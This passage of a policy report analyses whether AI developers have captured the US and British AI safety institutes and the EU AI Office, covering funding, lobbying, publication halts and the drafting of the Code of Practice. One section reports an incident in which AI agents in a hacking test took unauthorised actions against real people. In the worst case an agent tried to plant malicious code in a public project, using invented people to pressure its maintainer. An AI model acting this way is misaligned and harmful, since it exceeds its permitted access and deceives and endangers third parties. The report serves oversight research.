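Here, in about a month, policy may have moved towards what developers wanted. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, had warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation. If developers talked officials out of a plan that would have protected the public, this could be capture of the White House rather than the institute.

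The evidence is weak, though. "Considering" an idea may mean only that one official had mentioned it, and Sacks may have held his views long before any company lobbied him. Mandatory approval also may not have served the public, since it could have delayed models that help hospitals and banks defend their computers. An investigator would need earlier drafts of the order and a record of who objected to them.

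### The publication halt

According to unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal report, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. A White House national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the institute.

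OpenAI, by contrast, had talked to officials about preserving the institute's power and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. This doesn't prove the institute was independent, since a company may defend a tester because it finds the tests comfortable. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd praised the institute's experts as a "trusted resource" for leading AI companies.

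But OpenAI could not protect the institute, even if it had captured it. In an iron triangle, an agency with the support of a major client and a friendly legislator should be fairly safe. The White House overruled both supporters, which fits Terry Moe's argument that agencies answer to the president as well as to Congress.

Silence still benefits any developer whose model did badly. The Associated Press reported that some critics feared the institute's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. That fear is reasonable, but it is not evidence that a developer asked for silence.

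### Reports on Chinese models continued

During the halt, the institute still published assessments of two Chinese models. It finished the first on 8 July, 22 days after the model came out, and published it on 17 July as NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On 23 July, a week after the second model came out, it released a joint evaluation with the British institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institute could still publish quickly when it had permission, so a shortage of money or staff is a poor explanation for its silence about American models.

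A senator's complaint may have helped. On 30 June, Ted Budd announced that he had asked Cairncross and another presidential adviser, Michael Kratsios, to have the institute resume publishing research on frontier AI models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His letter praised the institute for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, the kind of work that reappeared in July. However, the timing is the only sign that he had any effect.

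In the joint evaluation, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The institutes also set the models 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading American models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. Because the written findings gave only averages for these American models, a bank could learn that they were better at attacking but not which developer's model was the most dangerous.

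Secrecy does not easily explain this pattern, because the institutes disclosed findings that might interest an attacker. They reported that Kimi K3 had completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards had not stopped it. Officials may be more protective of American models, or the testing agreements may limit what the institute can reveal about them. The two Chinese companies let anyone download their models, so the institute depends less on their cooperation.

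American developers benefit when the government publicises their Chinese rivals' weaknesses and says little about their own. But the president also wants American companies to lead, and the institute was already publishing such comparisons before the halt. In late 2025, for example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the Chinese model lagged behind the best American ones. Two reports are also a small sample. If half of the institute's finished assessments concerned Chinese models and it published two at random, both would be about Chinese models roughly a quarter of the time.

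A list of finished but unpublished assessments would be much more informative. If officials had withheld flattering reports on American models along with embarrassing ones, White House control or secrecy would explain the halt better than capture. If they had withheld only the embarrassing ones, capture would be more likely.

At least one reported omission seems to go against American developers' interests. Khanna, relying on press reports, complained that the institute had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although it was supposed to publish such work "as appropriate" under the president's AI Action Plan. American companies would presumably want customers to know that a Chinese rival's models repeat the Communist Party's views. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the halt and the other changes by 1 September.

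### Who decided which models to release?

In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a newsletter article about GLM-5.2. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

The institute had only a peripheral part in these decisions, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. The Commerce Department formally restricted the Anthropic models, but in practice, Transformer reports, the decision came out of a struggle between people with influence over the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

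The institute played a small role because it lacked authority. A developer that wanted to influence a release would have done better to lobby the White House than to ask the institute for a softer test, so industry could have shaped the decision without capturing the institute.

The restrictions lost Anthropic customers, so they don't look like capture by Anthropic. They might have been a favour to a rival, part of the feud that reportedly led to Burns losing his job, or an honest response to dangerous models. The institute's tests could help to distinguish these explanations. If it had found Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 equally good at attacking computers, restricting one and approving the other would look suspicious. Security would be the simplest explanation if it had found Mythos 5 far more dangerous. An investigator would also need to know what the business leaders told the president.

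The US institute may also have found fewer vulnerabilities than its British counterpart. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their safety documents for these models, credited the British institute with several vulnerabilities and the US institute with none. The British institute has more than three times as many staff, which could explain the gap. But the developers may have left out flaws that the US institute reported to them in confidence.

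### The unpublished testing framework

According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it. Earlier that summer, Transformer relayed a report that the institute would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards.

Security is a good reason to hide some of the framework, such as the exact tests for whether a model can help build a weapon, but a weaker reason to hide how long the government may test a model, who chooses the tests and whether a developer can block publication. Developers can refuse to take part, so the terms must be tolerable to them, but that would be true of any voluntary scheme.

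A clause that let developers veto publication would be a much stronger sign of capture, especially if drafts showed that officials had dropped a stricter version after companies objected. If the framework instead gave White House officials the veto, that would suggest political control. A copy with the sensitive tests blacked out could settle this without helping an attacker.

### Closer to the White House

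By October the institute had its current name, but its mission had hardly changed. That month Trump announced a new body to lead his AI policy, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. He put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge.

Citing an unnamed White House official, The Information reported in October that three senior officials at the institute would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Kratsios. According to Reuters's summary of the report, an unnamed Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited the two advisers six months earlier to help manage the institute. If so, they gained a direct role in about April, the month Burns lost his job, and before the announcement disappeared and the publication halt began. That one change in who ran the institute could explain much of its later record. But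 the advisers may have taken over without an invitation, which a Commerce official might prefer not to admit.

In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement had already begun informally. Supporters argue that being closer to the president could raise the institute's profile and perhaps its funding. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, saw a push to treat model safety as a security matter that requires secrecy. Both could be right, because officials might take the findings more seriously while telling the public less about them.

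The arrangement is the clearest sign of White House control, but it could also make capture easier. A developer that disliked a finding would only have to persuade one or two presidential advisers, who could overrule the evaluators in private. The developer might succeed even if everyone at the institute was honest and thought the finding was correct.

Events since then suggest that the government may bypass the institute instead. On 17 November Representative Josh Gottheimer called for compulsory reviews of powerful models, and his bill would assign those reviews to the National Security Agency. On 3 December administration officials discussed plans that include outside auditors with companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no role for the institute. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil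 rights and technology nonprofit, had already asked in the Associated Press report what government testing was for if companies hired their own evaluators. If the institute's tests no longer mattered, developers would have little reason to capture it.

Congress may soon obtain some of the missing records. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, whereas Khanna could only ask for answers.

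An inquiry could start with the messages that officials and developers exchanged before the June halt and the assessments then awaiting publication. A developer's request to hold back an embarrassing report would greatly strengthen the case for capture. If the messages contained only developers' objections to the halt and officials' arguments about who should run the tests, the White House would more likely be responsible for it.

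## What have Congress and the AI companies done about the US institute's money and powers?

Most politicians and companies that have commented on the US institute's budget want to increase it. Yet Congress gave the institute $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In late November 2026, the institute still had no statute establishing it and no power to make a developer do anything. Its funding and powers had both become tied to a dispute about whether states may regulate AI.

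### Ten, twenty or a hundred million dollars

The institute has a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps federal agencies replace old computer systems. Such a loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. For comparison, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls.

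Obernolte's bill to establish the institute in law, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. But the institute would get the money only if Congress also provided it in an appropriations law, so its budget could stay at $10 million even if the bill passed.

Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the amount to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire. Roll Call reported that he said nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured an increase but did not want to endanger the bill. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the funding amendment.

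Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that a bill cannot authorise more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. Its sources said the rule stopped larger amounts before anyone formally introduced them, which differs from Roll Call's account of the meeting. Neither outlet reports that a company asked for the lower figure.

If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, including computing, $10 million would pay for 20, $20 million for 40 and $100 million for 200. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that the institute needed more resources, partly because the people it wants to hire can earn much more in industry.

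More money might not lead to more testing, though. In January, Kratsios endorsed writing the institute into law but wanted it to focus on standards, which he said would help AI spread across many industries (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). A February Senate bill from two Democrats and two Republicans would also write the institute into law and have government and industry experts develop voluntary standards.

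### The price of a bigger budget

The $100 million figure came from the Great American AI Act, the 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft combined more money for the institute with federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but would still have let them regulate how people use them.

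In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against an earlier attempt at preemption, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In exchange for preemption, the new draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). These duties would have expired after three years, like the freeze on state laws, unless Congress renewed them.

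The offer did not satisfy the critics. The AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions, said it could not accept any attempt to restrict what states can do. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the tech industry would use the freeze to get state laws struck down in court. Transformer judged that the preemption clause had left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

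Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. H.R. 9363 covered the institute and left out preemption. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, covered the safety duties and a narrower form of preemption, which would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

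Obernolte also tried to put the $100 million for the institute into H.R. 9363, where it would not have helped him get limits on state laws. So he seems to have wanted the institute to have the money, rather than offering it only to win support for preemption, as a critic could claim.

After the November elections, he still hoped the House would pass the summer's AI legislation before Democrats take control on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The version the article describes would give the institute $100 million a year until 2029. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again.

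Trahan is meanwhile rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a "floor" (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). If federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, a state could require a report within five days but could not allow 30. The bill as introduced would also block the five-day rule.

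### Power for somebody else

Several bills would let the government compel developers to act, but they mostly give that power to officials outside the institute. Gottheimer's bill would put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of compulsory reviews. A bill by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

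H.R. 9363 would only order a study of whether the institute should have more authority. The licensing role in the June draft would have given the institute real power over auditors but less over developers. Congress could therefore regulate AI much more strictly and still leave the institute weak.

This is defensible because the NSA already has staff with security clearances and long experience of cyberattacks. Legislators may also be reluctant to give a shutdown power to an office with a $10 million budget.

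A legal power to review models can also depend on funding. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. But if the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway (MeriTalk). If developers submitted ten models and reviewers could finish only four in 60 days, the other six could be released without a completed review. Under such a law, a company that wanted weak reviews could persuade Congress to keep the office short of staff instead of trying to influence the reviewers.

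### Questions about the missing reports

Budd and Khanna questioned the administration's secrecy about AI testing, and five Democratic senators raised a related problem on 3 August. They asked the administration to clarify within 30 days its policy on limiting access to advanced models, and said that proper evaluation would ultimately require a statute (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

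These letters are fire alarms in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and they show that this kind of oversight can work even for an obscure testing office. But the Associated Press found the publication halt still in force in November. A letter cannot force officials to publish, but Congress could make publication a condition of the institute's funding.

### What developers asked for

OpenAI has called for the institute to have more money and stronger powers, which is the clearest evidence of a developer's position on the institute itself. Companies have been more divided over state laws.

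Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed a California law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

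A month earlier, OpenAI had written to California's governor with a different proposal. It wanted the state to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The US institute signs such agreements.

Lobbying disclosures are less informative than these public positions. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Companies list the subjects and bills they lobbied on but don't have to disclose which side they took, so a company that listed H.R. 9363 could have supported or opposed giving the institute $100 million.

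### The election campaigns

People connected to rival developers funded opposing sides in the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which noted that two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

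| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers include | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is a poor measure of its influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win anyway. Its support may still affect how they vote in office, but that would show up in their voting records rather than in the election results.

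The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race, according to an analysis of federal election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The spending on his race was more than twice the institute's annual appropriation. Public First spent more on the race than Leading the Future did, and Bores lost.

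Campaign money can also influence legislators it isn't spent against. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, told Wired that Leading the Future had tried to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to the issue. Both effects are possible. To measure the intimidation, a researcher would have to find legislators who abandoned plans for a bill after seeing what happened to Bores.

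The records are incomplete. Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. And the campaigns concerned AI regulation in general, so the totals do not measure efforts to influence the institute's budget.

### Do safety-minded developers want to shut out rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he thought harmed start-ups. In this report's terms, he was alleging entry-barrier capture.

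The best evidence for his view is that Anthropic's political and philanthropic allies overlap and want stricter rules. Brad Carson co-founded Public First, which Anthropic backs, and is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the June draft's limits on state laws. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which funds work on AI policy. A developer that already pays for extensive safety testing would gain if the law made its competitors pay too.

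But people who sincerely fear advanced AI would also fund one another, invest in a developer they trusted and campaign for strict laws. The rules are better evidence than the friendships. California's law and the June draft both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties would apply to Anthropic but not to a start-up with $20 million in revenue, so they would be a poor way to keep start-ups out.

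The threshold protects medium-sized challengers less well. If two audits a year cost $10 million, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, but 0.02% for one with $50 billion. A critic could make a stronger case by showing that Anthropic had resisted cheaper audits for smaller rivals, or had supported a costly duty that did little for safety. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has a stake in the argument.

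### Does the industry want a weak institute instead of a law?

The opposite accusation is that developers praise a voluntary institute because it helps them avoid binding rules, which would be corrosive capture. The best evidence is OpenAI's letter to California, in which it proposed that an agreement companies could leave should substitute for compliance with a binding state law. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also helped to fund a campaign for light federal regulation, although he donated his own money and reportedly backed out of giving another $25 million in September.

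OpenAI can reasonably reply that a company operating in fifty states may sincerely prefer one set of rules, and that a developer that wanted a weak tester would have little reason to ask for a better-funded one. The letter also accepted the European code, which is backed by a binding law.

The leading developers also don't seem to oppose every legal duty. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said both the large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. But support for the June draft's auditors, whose recommendations a developer could have ignored, is weaker evidence of good faith than support for an auditor who could delay a release.

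Each accusation could be true of a different company, or of the same company at different times. A developer might support strict rules for a danger it has already dealt with and resist them for one it has not.

### Does the triangle fit?

The Science Committee voted unanimously to authorise twice what the institute currently receives, its leading members wanted more, and OpenAI lobbied in the same direction. This contradicts the simplest version of the triangle, in which the committee and the industry keep oversight weak by keeping the agency short of money. The obstacles were a budget ceiling, a crowded legislative calendar, the White House and a dispute over preemption that drew in unions, state lawmakers and privacy groups. This looks more like one of Heclo's issue networks than a closed alliance of committee, agency and industry.

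A subtler version of the capture argument fits better, in which legislators, developers and the institute itself all support an institute that cannot compel anyone. Legislators can say they have acted on AI safety, the institute gets money and a secure legal position, and developers get a government tester that they can turn away. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that H.R. 9363 would let the institute do much the same as it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

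This version can explain almost anything, because it holds that developers want weak oversight whether they support the institute or oppose it. Committee jurisdiction could also explain the missing powers. The Science Committee handles federal research, while rules for companies belong largely to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which received the FRONTIER Act. H.R. 9363 may omit those powers because its sponsors wanted to keep it in a friendly committee.

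Developers' reactions to different bills would help to separate the motives. Each column shows what a company with one main aim should do.

| Proposal | Shut out rivals | Avoid binding law | Have one national rule | Make AI safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More money for the institute, but no new powers | Little interest | Support | Little interest | Support |
| Strict federal law that replaces state laws | Support | Oppose | Support | Probably support |
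| Strict federal floor, with stricter state laws allowed | Support | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| Strict federal law with free audits for smaller firms | Oppose | Oppose | Support | Support |

Support for the institute's budget is weak evidence of a company's motives, because a company that wants safer AI and one that wants to avoid binding law would both give it. A company's response to the second proposal is better evidence. If a developer says it opposes state laws only because it wants a single rule, it should accept a strict federal law that replaces them. Trahan's rewrite will test support for the third proposal. A company that supported the FRONTIER Act in July but turns against it once it lets states go further probably cared a great deal about preemption, though the table can't show whether it wanted uniform rules or weak ones.

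A company can publicly endorse a bill while privately asking for amendments that remove its main provisions, so investigators would need successive drafts of H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act, and the messages that companies sent about them. The most useful clause to trace is the one that lets developers ignore their auditors' recommendations. If legislators wrote it before any company asked, they may have distrusted private auditors. If an earlier draft made the recommendations binding, and several developers got that changed without showing that the duty was unworkable, that would be the first solid evidence for the subtler triangle.

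## Do the British institute and the EU AI Office show the same dependence?

Like the US institute, the British institute needs developers' permission to test new models, but it has far more money and still publishes findings about American models. The EU AI Office can demand information from developers and fine them, which neither institute can do, but it still gets much of its information from the companies it regulates. The best-documented dispute about industry influence on any of the three bodies concerns the EU's Code of Practice, which experts drafted before the office could enforce anything.

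### Who pays for the British institute?

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer describes that funding as almost six times the US institute's, while the Associated Press implies it is about eight times. The two estimates differ mainly because only Transformer counts half of the US institute's two-year loan.

In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* valued £120 million at $161 million. At that rate, £66 million is about $89 million, or 5.9 times $15 million (with the loan) and 8.9 times $10 million (without it). The Associated Press may have used an older exchange rate. Neither ratio compares spending on tests alone, because the British institute also runs a large research programme.

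That month the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gave no period for the money, but over three years it would add £40 million a year. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, had asked in its Budget submission for an increase and called the result "a welcome win" in *Budget Bytes*. Like OpenAI's support for the US institute, techUK's support could reflect respect for good testing or relief that the tester cannot compel anyone. Ministers also had their own reason to spend more, because AI agents had attacked several outside organisations that summer.

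Public money pays for the institute itself, but developers help fund one of its research programmes, the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million, with £5.6 million, about a fifth, coming from OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also support the project, and one of its seven advisory board members works at Google DeepMind.

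If OpenAI withdrew its support, no evaluator would lose a salary, so OpenAI has much less leverage than it would if it paid a fee that funded inspections. But the institute would have to shrink what the government calls a flagship project, and a director might consider that before embarrassing a donor.

The AI Biosecurity Lab, another new British body that is separate from the institute, will depend on developers more heavily. It will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Providing the credits costs the developers less than the listed price of using their models, but the lab would have to pay the full price to replace them. A minister who wanted to protect that arrangement would have a reason to avoid a quarrel between the developers and the institute.

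### Where its staff come from

Several of the institute's leaders used to work for developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led an AI governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor.

Others have different backgrounds and views. Adam Beaumont, who served as interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute's advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, who signed the public letter calling for a pause in AI development.

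The shared identity Kwak describes could therefore make the staff either lenient or strict. The institute lists where its leaders came from but not where its former staff went, so outsiders cannot check whether evaluators were more lenient with the developers that later hired them.

Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. This helps the institute's findings reach the top of government, which may be one reason Transformer thinks the institute has more influence than its American counterpart. It also means a developer with a complaint could take it to one person who influences both the tests and the policy.

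### An unwelcome finding

The clearest evidence of the institute's independence is its *Incident Report* on its own mistakes. The report, published a week after the event, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a test in July 2026. The institute had given seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. Developers let the institute switch off their filters against cyberattacks because it is a trusted tester, and it had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

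In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are rough at best, because some agents reused accounts left by earlier agents, so the runs were not independent.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

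The British institute, AISI, admitted that it had given the agents open internet access without monitoring them as they worked. It had also misconfigured some tasks, so agents wrongly believed they could not succeed within the rules. It promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and planned to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident.

The institute showed some independence by naming the models, since it needs both companies' permission to test their next ones. But it would have been difficult to stay silent, because the malicious code was on a public website and the institute had to warn the site's owner and the people the agent had contacted. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just disclosed similar incidents, so the news did them less harm than it would have a month earlier. Disclosing a flaw that only the institute and one developer knew about would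 take more independence.

Companies may not mind other findings that look bad for them. When the institute reported in December that OpenAI's models had completed the Zero Energy attack, it warned the public about a danger, but it also confirmed that the models were very capable. A company can use that in its marketing much more easily than a finding that its model lies to strangers.

After the July incident, the institute announced changes to its own tests but none at Anthropic or OpenAI, which were still helping it investigate. The best sign that developers act on its work is their own safety documents, which credit it with finding several vulnerabilities. However, a company may mention only the flaws it has fixed.

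It is less clear what the institute has agreed not to publish. It advertises "privileged access" to how companies develop their models but doesn't explain what it must keep confidential in return. It can evidently name a developer in a critical report, as it did in August. But in its joint evaluation with the US institute in July, it gave only averages for the leading American models. The reason could be its agreements with companies, the US institute's wishes or an ordinary editorial decision.

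### Access that a third party can stop

The British institute often gets better access than any customer, because developers switch off safeguards for it and let it test models before release. But it cannot require this access, so it had no recourse when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without the institute's testing.

If the White House also asked developers to hold back further models, as Politico reported, the British institute depends on a foreign government as well as on the developers. More money would not have changed this, and a British law might not have either. Parliament could fine a company that sold an untested model in Britain, but it would have little power over a model that the company kept in the United States.

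The episode doesn't look like capture. Anthropic may have had no choice, and the institute's director told a parliamentary committee chair about the missing model instead of covering for the company.

### A body with legal powers

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. In extreme cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

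A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. By Laffont and Tirole's logic, fines this large give developers a strong reason to lobby, and developers began lobbying well before the office could impose any.

The office also has sources that developers do not control. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously through a whistleblower tool, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer. For example, a firm that sells software to hospitals might report that a developer had not given it the documents the law requires. These are fire alarms in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, but the software firm may hesitate to complain about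 a supplier it cannot replace, and the complaints tool for the general public does not cover developers' duties for general-purpose models.

### Who shaped the Code of Practice?

The AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice details how a company can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Code offers a simple way to comply. A weak passage in the Code can therefore soften a duty without any change in the law.

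The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, starting in September 2024. They led four working groups and took comments from about 1,000 participants at first and more than 1,400 by the end. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, two months late.

Developers thought the drafts demanded too much. In a confidential lobby paper from early 2025, quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Another lobby paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, from the German parliament's register, objected to "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

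In the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), civil society groups asked that the Code also require developers to assess their models for risks to fundamental rights and to children, rather than leave this to the companies that build products with those models.

By contrast, the third draft, in March 2025, put risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy on an optional list, as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the drafts were narrowing a law legislators had already agreed, and called this a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

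Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, and LobbyControl, a German group, investigated how the AI Code of Practice was drafted. They found that developers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs of the working groups, and that fifteen American companies took part, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. They also found that other workshop participants could mostly only vote for questions on an online platform (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels.

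The two accounts conflict on whether the extra workshops gave developers an advantage, and the invitations and minutes could help to settle this. Developers know best whether a proposed test is feasible, which is an innocent reason to hold the workshops. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some people outside industry praised how inclusive the process was, though they found the pace and the technical detail hard to manage.

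Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

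This case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard than anything in the US institute's record. The AI Act supplies a benchmark for the public interest, the third draft arguably moved away from it, and at least one developer had pressed for a weaker text shortly before. But there is no proof that the pressure caused the change. CDT itself attributed the optional list to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk counts only if a model's most advanced capabilities cause it. The drafters' side had also argued that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models. A lawyer could hold either view in good faith. Showing capture would require evidence that developers had asked for this particular change and that the experts would not otherwise have made it.

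Birhane and colleagues go further, writing that the Code was diluted at every stage. The optional list is evidence of only one change. Supporting the broader claim would require comparing all the drafts, clause by clause, with what each group had requested, much as Yackee and Yackee compared American rules with the comments on them.

Developers did not get everything they wanted. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported that technology companies pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act, and that it refused at the time. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, but it began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on schedule. The Commission still lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that the most advanced developers must address, so the dispute over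 the Code did not remove that duty from the law.

### Four months of enforcement

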